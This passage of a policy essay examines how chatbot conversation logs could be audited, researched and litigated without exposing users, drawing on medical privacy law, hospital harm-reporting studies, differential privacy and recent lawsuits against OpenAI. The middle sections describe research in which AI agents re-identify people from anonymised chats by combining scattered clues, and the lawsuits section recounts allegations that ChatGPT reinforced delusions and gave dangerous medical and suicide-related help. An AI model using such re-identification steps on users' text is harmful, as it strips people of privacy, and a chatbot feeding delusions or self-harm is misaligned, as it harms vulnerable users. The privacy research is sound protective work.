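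Part 2 also binds many of the people who receive the records, whereas HIPAA mostly doesn't restrict recipients outside health care. Researchers must resist in court any improper attempt to get the records from them. If auditors or researchers received patients' names without consent, a judge can't authorise them to use those names in a criminal investigation of a patient. HHS's *Fact Sheet 42 CFR Part 2 Final Rule* suggests that a court order would be enough for audit records, but the regulation is stricter. Prosecutors can still ask a judge for the clinic's own copy of the records.

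Investigators can also get a court order for records in a case against the clinic, sometimes without warning it first, but they may not use the records to prosecute its patients. An AI regulator needs a very similar rule, so that it can read a log to find out whether a chatbot encouraged a user to take drugs, without exposing the user to a drugs charge.

Anything the patient told the clinic in confidence has extra protection. A court can order its disclosure only to protect against a threat to life or of serious injury, to investigate an extremely serious crime, or if the patient has already raised the subject in the proceedings. A privilege modelled on *Jaffee* would probably keep the earlier imagined user's message, "I killed him and I can't sleep", out of court, but under Part 2's rules a prosecutor could ask a judge for it. Part 2's rules might have protected Bradley Heppner better than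 that user, because the regulation's examples of extremely serious crimes are all violent or involve child abuse or neglect, and his was fraud. Some people will think a $150 million fraud should count, and a legislature could add it to the list, though each addition would slightly weaken the promise of confidentiality to users.

Part 2, the federal rule on addiction treatment records, is a poor model for referring AI users to the police. A clinic may report suspected child abuse and crimes against its staff or on its premises. Otherwise, it generally needs a court order to tell the police that a patient has threatened someone, unless the warning doesn't reveal that the person is in addiction treatment. OpenAI could hardly conceal that a threat came from a chat, because the police would need to know that to judge it. HIPAA's exception for imminent threats is a better starting point.

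### What hospitals fail to record

Hospitals have licensed staff, legal duties to report and a federal privilege for their safety analyses, yet they fail to record about half of the harm they do. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, found this by repeatedly looking for harm that hospitals might have missed and then asking them what they had recorded.

In its latest study, published in July 2025, OIG followed up on 299 cases of harm it had already identified among 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2018. It surveyed the hospitals in 2023, and 154 of them answered questions about 266 of the cases. According to Advisory Board (2025), the hospitals had failed to capture 49% of these cases in any incident-reporting or other surveillance system, and it was unclear whether they had captured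 another 16%. They had definitely captured the remaining 94 cases, or 35%.

Hospitals missed 46% of the uncaptured cases because staff didn't think that what had happened was harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions and recommends that federal agencies agree on a common list of harms. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. OIG had enough information on 48 of the captured cases to check whether hospitals had investigated them, and they had investigated 17.

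Hospitals reported very few of these cases to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured cases. They reported five of those 15, and another seven voluntarily. Hospitals are therefore known to have reported 12 of the 266 cases to an outside body, less than 5%. The numbers are small and the care took place eight years ago, but the result is hard to attribute to chance. Nursing homes did somewhat better with a more obvious kind of harm, but still failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of the office's studies.

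An earlier study, in 2012, found that hospital incident-reporting systems captured only about 14% of harm. Staff hadn't considered another 61% reportable, and the remaining 25% was of a kind they usually reported but hadn't this time, according to HHS OIG. The 14% can't be compared directly with the later study's 35%, which also included harm picked up by other kinds of surveillance. The share of hospitalised Medicare patients who were harmed barely changed, from about 27% in October 2008, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, to 25% in October 2018. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* notes that 43% of the later harm was preventable.

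We can't tell from these studies whether the 2005 Act helped, because nobody knows how much hospitals would have recorded without it. The studies do show that protecting people who report isn't enough if they don't recognise incidents. A reviewer at OpenAI who reads a calm, polite chat about medicines could easily miss a dangerous dosing schedule, just as nurses miss harm they have come to think of as normal.

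Patients can fill some of the gaps in hospitals' incident reporting. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which staff reported most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers found others. OIG could measure the gaps only because it had its own list of harms to compare with the hospitals' records. An auditor with a random sample of chats would also have such a list.

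### Whether reporting keeps people away

HHS justifies Part 2 partly by saying that fear of prosecution deters people from entering addiction treatment. When HHS began civil enforcement of the regulation in February 2026, the official in charge predicted that it would encourage more people to seek treatment, according to HHS. Both claims are plausible, but neither is based on a measured effect. They are hard to test because Part 2 has protected patients in most addiction programmes since the 1970s, so there is no obvious group of unprotected patients for comparison.

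HIV testing offers better evidence. In the 1990s several American states began requiring clinics to give health departments the names of people who tested positive. Many people expected this to frighten patients away. In a 1998 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Allyn Nakashima and colleagues compared the number of tests at publicly funded sites in six states before and after the change. Testing rose in four states. It fell by about 10% in Louisiana and 2% in Michigan, but it had already been declining in both. Within the state totals, however, testing fell among some groups, including people who inject drugs, who have the most to fear from the authorities, in some of the states.

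Confidentiality may affect what people say more than whether they come. In a 1997 experiment, also in *JAMA*, Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian high-school students. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in some recordings, promised it with exceptions in others, and made no promise in the rest. About 47% of students who heard either promise were willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as sex and drugs, compared with 39% of those who heard none. But 62% of the students who heard about the exceptions were willing to come back, compared with 72% of those who heard the unconditional promise. The students were imagining an appointment, so the real effects could be larger or smaller.

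The two studies are broadly consistent. People seem to tolerate being reported by name to a health department, which aims to control disease and has little interest in punishing them, though exceptions to confidentiality make some people more guarded. Neither study tested reports to the police. The nearest evidence is Edwards's estimate that therapists' duties to warn increase homicides, and it is weak. For chatbots, I expect a confidential report about the system to deter almost nobody and a police referral to deter more people, but nobody has measured either effect.

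### Which rules need a profession

Medicine can leave much to a doctor's judgement because she has trained for years, usually knows the patient and can lose her licence. A reviewer at OpenAI has no such training or licence, doesn't know the user and may have only a few minutes with the text. The company has hundreds of millions of users and a commercial interest in how each case turns out. Hospitals have commercial interests too, and OIG's figures suggest that having licensed staff does little to make them report. But licensing does give patients someone to hold responsible when a confidence is broken.

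The rules that depend most on professional judgement would therefore be risky to copy. HIPAA's threat exception presumes that a hospital acted in good faith if it relied on its actual knowledge or a credible source. That presumption is sensible for a psychiatrist who has seen a patient for a year, but for a chatbot provider it could excuse the referral of almost any conversation that a reviewer found alarming. A law for providers would need to replace the presumption, for example with a written threshold and review by an independent threat assessor.

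Part 2's new single consent would be worse for chatbot users. A patient signs it in a clinic whose main business is treating her, whereas a chatbot provider would put it in the terms of service, where nearly everyone would click "agree" without reading it.

Other rules depend on the record and not on who holds it. Part 2 already applies to billing companies, data processors and researchers who have never met a patient. At least five of medicine's rules could work for AI providers without a profession behind them:

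- A regulator, auditor or researcher who receives a log may not use it, or let anyone else use it, to investigate the user.
- Reports identify the user by a code, and the provider keeps the key.
- A user's consent to the use of a chat in legal proceedings must be separate from every other consent. Part 2 already requires this for patients, and it would stop a provider from hiding the consent in its terms of service.
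- Anyone who wants to use a log against a user must persuade a judge that other sources are inadequate and that the need outweighs the harm. The judge then releases only the essential parts.
- The company's safety analysis stays out of lawsuits, but the original log does not become secret merely because the company attached it to the analysis.

The fourth rule would be difficult to apply at scale. Part 2 gives a patient notice and a chance to respond before a court releases her records in a civil case. That is manageable for one patient, but not for the 20 million chats that a court ordered OpenAI to hand over in the copyright case. Those chats were also de-identified, and Part 2 only limits disclosure of records that would identify a patient, so the same rule for AI chats might not have protected them.

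All five rules would also need an enforcer. Until February 2026, Part 2 could be enforced only through criminal penalties. Now patients can complain to HHS, which can investigate and fine violators. Licensing boards can also discipline doctors who improperly disclose patient information. No board licenses OpenAI, so a law on chat logs would need to include fines from the start, along with an agency willing to impose them.

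## Whether auditors and researchers can study conversations without exposing users

A code such as "K-417" can replace a patient's name in a report to the FDA, but it can't conceal the identity of a chatbot user who describes herself in what she types. Even if an auditor or researcher has no interest in who she is, someone who steals their copy of the conversation might work it out from the text.

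### Why text is harder to strip than a table

In a table, identifying details such as dates of birth and postcodes sit in known columns. Before releasing it, a statistician can delete those details or make them less exact, then check that every remaining combination matches several people. Even tables can expose people, however. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a set of supposedly anonymous hospital records by comparing birth dates, sexes and postcodes with the electoral roll.

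Identifying details can appear anywhere in a conversation, rather than in set columns as in a table. A user may mention her town in the third message and her job in the fortieth, and reveal her illness only by naming a drug. The sentence "I'm the only vet on the island" identifies one person without giving a name, number or address. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its filter for the chats contractors read can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

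Removing more text from a conversation protects the user better but also removes evidence. In the Lyon case, if an editor deleted the name of the drug and how often the man took it, an investigator would have nothing useful left to study. The problem is worse in the suicide and delusion cases, because the details that identify someone, such as a divorce or a lost job, are often the ones the chatbot was responding to.

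The best-known failure involved search queries, which are much shorter than chats. In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 people, replacing each username with a number. Within days, *New York Times* reporters traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly because she had searched for people with her surname and for services in her town.

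### How four people become one

A little arithmetic shows how quickly harmless details add up. Suppose an incident report says that a user lives in a town of 20,000, belongs to an age band that covers one person in ten, and has a job that one person in 500 does:

- Town: 20,000 × 1/10 × 1/500 = 4 people
- Region of 2 million: 2,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/500 = 400 people

Naming the region instead of the town therefore hides the user among a hundred times as many people.

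The calculation assumes that the details are independent, so that people in this age band are as likely as anyone else to have the job, and the job is as common in the town as elsewhere. But real details are often linked. On those assumptions, the town would have about 40 people with this job, but if nearly all are young and the report describes a woman in her sixties, she may be the only match. If the town's main employer hires for that job, there could be dozens of matches.

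Each further detail shrinks the group. If the report also gives the user's sex and an illness that affects one person in 100, the expected number of matches falls to 0.02 in the town, so the user is almost certainly the only one. In the region, it falls from 400 to 2. Making the area 100 times larger therefore offsets only one fact as rare as the illness, and a long conversation can contain dozens of such facts.

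### What language models can work out

Until recently, most people were protected because few strangers would spend a day reading their chats and searching the web to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave that work to an AI agent with internet access.

One of their tests used transcripts from Anthropic Interviewer, an AI tool that had questioned 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. Anthropic had published the interviews without names. The agent correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists, and 82% of the names it offered were right, so it probably got two wrong. Lermen and colleagues call the true rate uncertain. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had earlier linked six of 24 interviews from the same set to specific scientific publications.

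The agent did better with users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It identified about two-thirds of 338 people from their comments, and about 90% of its answers were correct. But to be able to check its answers, the researchers chose people whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, then hid the links. People who link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Scientists are also unusually easy to find, because they publish descriptions of their work under their own names.

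*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tried a similar attack on ChatGPT logs. From 1,916 anonymised sessions, a GPT-5 model picked out 30 that raised privacy concerns, leaving out those that were mostly debugging or grammar correction. In one case, the agent started with a rough location and an affiliation. It narrowed the search using the person's role and research topic, then hints about publications, and then matched events mentioned in the chats with public career histories. The researchers could confirm that it named the right person because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people. This one confirmed case shows that the attack can work on ordinary chats, but not how often it would succeed.

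Models can also infer personal traits without finding a name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested Llama 3.3, a freely available model, on chat histories after software had removed explicit personal details. The model scored 0.86 for a user's country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age band, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false answers. It usually settled on country and gender within the first 5% of a person's history.

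The model mistook half of the women for men and about half of the Pakistani users for Americans or Britons, and it did not correctly identify anyone over 45. These errors accidentally protect some users, but they could also lead an investigator to the wrong person.

Researchers often want a code that links all of one person's chats, but linking gives an attacker more clues to combine. Leaving out the code may not solve this, because a model might recognise the same writer in separate conversations. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) sets up a benchmark for this using real conversations, some of which it groups by a scrambled IP address and two technical details that the user's browser sends. The paper reports that non-English chats are so rare in its data that the language alone can identify the user.

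These experiments show that deleting names and addresses is no longer enough to make a log safe to publish, though they don't measure what share of ordinary ChatGPT users a determined stranger could name. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, time and technology available. A log that was legally anonymous in 2020 might therefore not be today, even if its text is unchanged.

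### Summaries that a machine writes

If the text is too revealing to hand over, researchers can ask a machine to read it and tell them only what many chats have in common. Anthropic described the first prominent system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out identifying details.
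2. Software groups conversations whose summaries have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything private.

Staff then browse the groups without opening any conversations. Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented chats with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

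OpenAI has used a related method. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues had models sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations into categories. No researcher read the messages, but the team could still report, for example, how much of ChatGPT's use was related to work.

Clio is good at finding common patterns that nobody thought to look for, but it is much less suited to finding rare failures. The company in the Lyon example found 14 other dangerous schedules, and a minimum group size could easily hide all of them. The summarising model might also miss the same errors as the chatbot. If it failed to flag methotrexate listed as daily instead of weekly, it would record only that a user had asked for a medicine schedule and received one. A researcher could tell the model to look for weekly medicines listed as daily, but only if she already suspected a problem.

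An outside researcher would also need Anthropic's permission, since outsiders can't run Clio on the company's logs. Anthropic chooses the questions and decides which answers to publish. When it uses Clio to look for misuse, a small number of authorised staff can trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts. That is sensible for catching a network of spammers, but it means users' anonymity depends on Anthropic's access rules as well as on the software.

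Publishing only totals doesn't fully protect people either. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the rules for releasing totals could submit crafted incident reports and work out a competitor's confidential details from the published figures. A similar trick might work against summaries of chats. An attacker could open fifty accounts and hold conversations very like the one he thinks his target had. The group of similar chats would then meet the minimum size for publication with only one real user in it.

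### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects against this kind of attack with a mathematical guarantee. The idea is to add enough randomness to a result that nobody can tell whether any particular person's data went into it. Formally, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e* to the power ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the data holder chooses. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

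Suppose a regulator asks how many users received a daily schedule for a weekly medicine, and the true answer is 15. With ε set to 0.5, one person's presence in the data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.65. The standard method then adds a random number that falls between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time, so the regulator would usually see something between 9 and 21. That is enough to show that the problem is real and affects more than one person. If the true answer were 15,000, the noise would hardly matter. If it were 1, the regulator couldn't distinguish it from 0, which is how the method is meant to protect that user.

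The protection weakens with each question. Ten questions at an ε of 0.5 can add up to an ε of 5, which allows a factor of about 148. The data holder therefore has to limit the total ε and stop answering when researchers reach that limit. It also has to apply the protection to each person rather than each chat, because someone who talks to a chatbot every day could otherwise influence a total hundreds of times.

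Differential privacy works far better for counts than for transcripts. In 2025, researchers at Google tried to apply it to conversations with Urania, a system that resembles Clio. Urania uses differentially private methods to group conversations and pick out keywords, and a model then describes each group from the keywords without seeing the chats. The privacy guarantee covers these descriptions, but they are based on much less information than the chats contain.

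Adding random noise would suit regular public statistics, such as how often a self-harm filter intervened each month, but it can't help an investigator who needs to know what a chatbot wrote to one person.

### Rooms that data cannot leave

Some researchers do need to examine individual records. Statistical agencies have long let them do so in secure rooms, either physical or online, where they can analyse confidential data but can't copy it. The researcher applies with a specific project, trains in confidentiality and works on the agency's computers. Staff check every table before she takes it out.

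Auditors and researchers have to check whether their results could expose someone when combined, as well as individually. One table might show that 41 users in a district discussed HIV treatment, and another that 40 users in the district who aren't teachers did. Subtracting the second number from the first reveals that exactly one teacher in the district discussed it.

A secure room limits what a researcher can take out, but she still reads private text and may recognise a neighbour. OpenSAFELY, a system for studying English patients' medical records, avoids most of this exposure. Researchers write their programs using dummy data. OpenSAFELY then runs the programs on the real records, returns only checked results, and publishes a log of the programs. A chatbot provider could run researchers' analyses on its stored chats in the same way. It could also run them inside sealed hardware like Meta's,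 though a sealed service that keeps no chats would have nothing to analyse.

The OpenAI study of how people use ChatGPT applied the idea on a small scale. To compare use across occupations, the researchers combined ChatGPT data with employment data in a secure environment that returned totals only for groups of at least 100 users. In a lawsuit, too, answering questions about users' chats exposes them less than handing the chats over. OpenAI says it offered *The New York Times* targeted searches of the court-ordered sample, an offer the newspaper rejected.

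The main weakness of the room is that if OpenAI runs it, OpenAI can see what researchers are looking for and could leave out embarrassing records without their knowing. A regulator or university could run it instead, but users' conversations would then be stored in a second place that hackers could attack. OpenSAFELY's approach of sending the program to the data avoids a second copy, but someone independent would still need to check that the data were complete.

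### Conversations that users give away

Researchers can avoid the company entirely by asking users. WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, came from people who received free access in return for agreeing that researchers could collect and share their chats. Another collection, ShareChat, contains over 140,000 conversations that users had shared themselves, according to *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*

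Donated logs let outsiders study whole conversations without a company's approval. Consent removes much of the ethical difficulty, although donors can't consent for other people they discuss, such as a sister who drinks. But donors aren't representative of all users. People who know that researchers will keep the log probably don't use the chatbot to plan a divorce, and people in the middle of a delusion are unlikely to volunteer. Donated logs are therefore much more useful for studying how chatbots behave than for estimating how many people they harm.

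Donated conversations would be more useful after an incident. A user who was harmed could donate the relevant conversation, or relatives could if the user had died. Comparing many such cases would show researchers what harmful conversations have in common, but not how often they occur.

### Different versions for different readers

Each of these methods suits some readers better than others. The levels of detail that Pustozerova and colleagues propose would separate reports for the public, reports that let someone reproduce an incident, and evidence for a court. They don't say exactly what should be in each. For the Lyon case, a reasonable division might be:

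| Reader | What the reader gets | What the company holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Standard categories: medicine, wrong frequency, hospital stay; the model and the quarter of the year | All of the conversation |
| An investigator reproducing the failure | The conversation without account data, plus the model's exact version and settings | The user's name and his unrelated chats |
| A court | The original log, with proof that nobody has altered it | Unrelated chats |

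The investigator would have to promise not to identify the man. That promise would matter more than any editing, because AI agents can identify someone from a few details.

It is hard to decide how broad the categories in the public version should be. Pustozerova and colleagues want each one to contain enough reports that no entry stands out. If "wrong frequency" is too narrow, a hospital worker in Lyon might recognise the only case that quarter. The category might also be missing or unreadable, because systems that protect privacy often suppress small counts or add enough noise to obscure them. If the category is just "medical error", another company can't tell what to test. Pustozerova and colleagues cite VERIS, a standard vocabulary for describing security breaches, as an example of a framework that uses categories.

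I would start with fairly broad public categories and let regulators publish a narrower category once enough reports had come in. Chatbot companies shouldn't have to wait for that. A regulator could warn them privately about weekly medicines after the first report, because the warning would need to describe only the model's mistake.

### What Article 40 opens

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to data that companies would prefer not to share. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

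A researcher applies to a national regulator, normally in the country where the company has its European base. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can keep the data secure and promise to publish her results free of charge. Her project must concern "systemic risks", which include risks to public health and fundamental rights. If the regulator approves, the company must provide the data, though it can ask for the request to be changed if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and let the regulator require that the data be used in a secure environment.

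Article 40 already covers some chatbots indirectly. X, a designated platform, has built the chatbot Grok into its service, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok under the same Act. A separate service such as ChatGPT is covered only if it is designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it.

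Researchers' access would depend heavily on the scope of any designation. If it covered only web search, a researcher could probably study which sources ChatGPT recommends to people who ask about vaccines. She would have a weaker claim to data on a user who spent six hours discussing suicide without triggering a search. Designating the whole chatbot would give her a much stronger claim to that data, but the regulator would still have to decide whether her project justified access to private conversations or whether aggregate data would be enough.

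### Why Bill C-34 stops short of the chats

Bill C-34, now before the Parliament of Canada, would create a similar route written with chatbots in mind. Under section 60, the new Digital Safety Commission could accredit organisations whose primary purpose is research or education and whose work relates to the purposes of the Act. It could not accredit individuals. An accredited organisation could see the inventories of data that operators must attach to their digital safety plans, and could then ask for specific items for a named research project.

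If the Commission agreed, it would order the operator to give the people listed in the request access. The order would set a time limit and any conditions on confidentiality, security and personal information (section 61). The operator could ask the Commission to change or cancel an order that caused it "undue hardship" (section 62), and the organisation could complain if the operator disobeyed (section 63). The Commission could publish a list of accredited organisations and the projects it had approved (section 64).

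These orders cover only data listed in the inventory, and section 58 excludes "content communicated during an interaction between the service and a user". So a researcher couldn't use an order to read conversations, even de-identified ones. She might get the data behind an operator's risk assessments, its measures of whether safeguards work, and its handling of users' complaints. This data could show that a crisis filter intervened half as often after an update, but not whether the people it missed were in danger.

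The bill has two less obvious gaps. An operator must summarise its own research on harmful chatbot behaviour in its safety plan, but the inventory doesn't have to include the underlying data unless the operator also used it for other parts of the plan. An operator answering an order also may not reveal the circumstances in which anyone notified the police about a user. This restriction protects investigations, but it would also prevent researchers from judging whether companies refer the right people, which was one of the main questions after Tumbler Ridge.

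Excluding chats is the safest choice for users, and it is defensible while there is no agreed way to de-identify chats. But Parliament could let the Commission run researchers' queries on the chats and release only totals that have been checked for identifying information, as OpenSAFELY does with medical records. Researchers would learn much more without reading any chats.

### What outside auditors see now

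Outsiders who check AI companies usually don't need to read users' conversations. Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, try to make a model misbehave with prompts they write themselves. In 2025 Anthropic also gave British and American government testers details of its safeguards and the scores its classifiers assigned, which helped them find weaknesses. Security auditors check whether a company follows its own rules, such as those on who can open customer data, usually by sampling access records.

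This protects users. Testers can still find out whether a safeguard fails when an expert attacks it, and security auditors can find out whether staff are snooping. But neither group learns how often the safeguard fails for an ordinary user who is tired, upset and 200 messages into a conversation.

If one conversation in 100,000 contained a serious failure, an auditor trying to estimate how often such failures occur would need a random sample of about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Reading them at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours and expose many people's conversations while producing very little evidence.

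A model could screen the chats before an auditor reads any. Suppose it searched a million conversations and flagged 1,000 that looked dangerous. The auditor could read those, then read 1,000 random chats from the rest to check for failures the model had missed. If she found none in the sample, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of the remaining chats contained one. The model could still have missed failures in almost 3,000 chats. To halve that limit, she would have to read twice as many random chats and still find no failures, which would expose more users' conversations.

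There is a trade-off between users' privacy and how sure anyone can be that a chatbot is safe. Reviewers could read a few thousand chats a year in a secure room, where they may not identify or report the users. I think an independent check on a service with 900 million users would justify that small loss of privacy, though people whose chats were sampled might disagree.

### The strangers who already read the chats

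The contractors who grade ChatGPT's replies probably read more real conversations than any other outsiders. Cox reports that they sometimes see whole conversations, and a person who works with the prompts told him that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing what they write. An independent auditor who asked for a sample of chats would be asking for less access than OpenAI already gives the contractors it pays to improve the product.

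Two ChatGPT users challenge that access in the proposed class action they filed in September 2026. According to Law360, they allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has ruled on the allegation.

Better de-identification would reduce the harm a contractor could do, but it wouldn't fully answer this complaint, because the users also accuse OpenAI of misleading them. Constantin reports that when Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. An audit scheme could face the same objection if users learned about it from a journalist. Providers could avoid most of the problem by telling users in the chat window, before they type, that independent auditors read a small random sample of conversations,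 how many they read last year, and what the law forbids them to do with the contents.

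## Whether confidentiality protects users or the companies

OpenAI has argued at length in court for its users' privacy, in a copyright case where their chats could be evidence against the company. When users' privacy and a company's interests overlap like this, people become suspicious of a legal privilege for chatbot conversations. A chat records what ChatGPT did as well as what the user said, so a rule that keeps it out of court could also keep OpenAI from being held responsible for its product. The International Center for Law and Economics adds that it is hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the provider examines them for training or advertising.

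Supporters can reply that the privilege doesn't have to belong to the provider. If only the user can invoke it, OpenAI can't use it to withhold a chat that the user wants a jury to read. This works well when the user is suing, but less well when somebody else is.

### Who can claim a privilege, and who can give it up

A privilege belongs to the client or patient, who can claim it or waive it (give it up), and not to the lawyer or therapist. In *In re Lifschutz* (1970), a Californian suing over an assault said it had caused him severe mental distress, and the defendant's lawyers wanted to question a psychiatrist who had treated him about ten years earlier. The psychiatrist, Joseph Lifschutz, refused, even though his patient had not claimed the privilege, and was jailed for contempt. The California Supreme Court held that Lifschutz had no privilege of his own to assert.

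California requires a therapist to claim the privilege for a patient who isn't there to do it. The International Center for Law and Economics leaves open whether an AI provider should be able, or required, to do the same. Requiring it would be safer than only allowing it, because OpenAI could otherwise choose in which lawsuits to protect its users' privacy.

The court in *Lifschutz* also held that a patient who makes his mental condition part of a lawsuit loses the privilege for what he told his therapist about that condition, because it would be unfair to claim damages for an illness and hide the evidence about it. The court limited the exception to the condition he had raised, leaving the rest of his psychiatric history privileged. Federal courts disagree about whether an ordinary claim of emotional distress triggers the exception.

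That limit would let a man who blames ChatGPT for his delusions keep his chats about an affair from OpenAI's lawyers. But it would be hard to apply. If he talked to ChatGPT for hours a day while he was ill, the company could argue that almost everything he typed bears on his state of mind. Some people with good claims may decide not to sue for that reason.

### When the user has died

Roth and Wexler cite *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), in which the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, had consulted a private lawyer nine days before he killed himself, and a federal prosecutor later demanded the lawyer's notes. The Court refused, partly because clients may care what happens to their reputations and families after they die.

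In California, the personal representative, usually the executor, exercises the privilege on a dead patient's behalf. The exception for lawsuits brought by patients expressly covers suits over a patient's death. A privilege modelled on these rules would therefore not stop a mother from using her daughter's chats to sue OpenAI over the daughter's suicide.

Giving executors control of a dead user's chats could still put the wrong person in charge. A woman who told ChatGPT she was afraid of her husband might have named him as her executor years earlier. Providers could let users choose a different person to control their chats after death. They could also let users choose deletion, but that would destroy the evidence if the chatbot had contributed to the death.

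### How families obtained the logs

Matthew and Maria Raine found their 16-year-old son's conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after he killed himself in April 2025. They printed more than 3,000 pages and quoted from them when they sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI responded that the quotations lacked context. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal and said ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times.

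A privilege held by the user would have made little difference in that case, because the parents wanted the conversations in evidence and OpenAI wanted more of them. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's lawyers also asked the family for a list of people who attended the boy's memorial service. Defence lawyers often make broad requests, but this one is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's concern for people's privacy in the copyright case.

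Families who can't unlock a dead relative's phone depend on the provider for access to the conversations. Most American states have adopted a model law on dead people's online accounts, which generally lets an executor read the content of messages only if the account holder consented or a court orders it. Its drafters had email in mind, and how it applies to conversations with an AI is unsettled.

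Victims who have no connection to the user's estate, or are at odds with it, are in a worse position. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoia about her. The complaint quotes conversations from videos he had posted online, and the estate said OpenAI had refused to provide the full logs.

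If Soelberg had held a privilege, his mother's estate could not have waived it. The exception for patients who sue wouldn't have applied either, since her estate was not suing on his behalf. The Tumbler Ridge victims also couldn't waive a privilege, because that right would belong to the estate of the woman who shot them. In such cases a privilege designed for users could protect OpenAI, even if the company had no right to invoke it.

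A legislature could prevent this with an exception for lawsuits over what the chatbot did. A judge would screen the conversation first, as with cockpit recordings. The exception would weaken the promise of confidentiality to users, since a stranger's lawsuit could expose their chats, but without the exception the people most seriously harmed might have no way to prove their case.

### Lawsuits by the states

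On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The complaints describe dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

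Florida had sued in June, and British Columbia sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Four more private suits were filed in San Francisco the same week. Lawyers expect these to join a coordinated proceeding that already includes many of the dozen earlier cases from the same advocacy group.

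A state suing under consumer protection law can't waive anyone's privilege. It can still prove a lot without strangers' chats by using OpenAI's advertising, its internal safety warnings, and tests in which an investigator poses as a 13-year-old. Families can also volunteer conversations. This evidence shows that ChatGPT can cause harm, but a state would need a broad sample of logs to show how often it did, and a privilege would give OpenAI a respectable reason to refuse to provide one.

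The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can consistently sue a company for collecting too much data and then ask to see some of it, but it should probably start with de-identified samples.

### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers joined the litigation. They wanted chat logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. A May 2025 court order required OpenAI to keep deleted chats. That continuing duty ended in September, and by then the parties were arguing over a sample of the logs.

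The publishers had proposed 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, which they eventually accepted. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had agreed to. The publishers wanted the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' articles. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that such chats made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

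Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all the chats, with identifying details removed. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), she reasoned that unrelated chats also mattered because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles.

OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge in December, arguing that the users had no stake in the case and no chance to object. It added that the de-identification process was not designed to remove facts that are private but don't identify anyone, such as a user's finances or immigration status. Those are good arguments, and research on how easily AI agents can identify people from text has since strengthened them.

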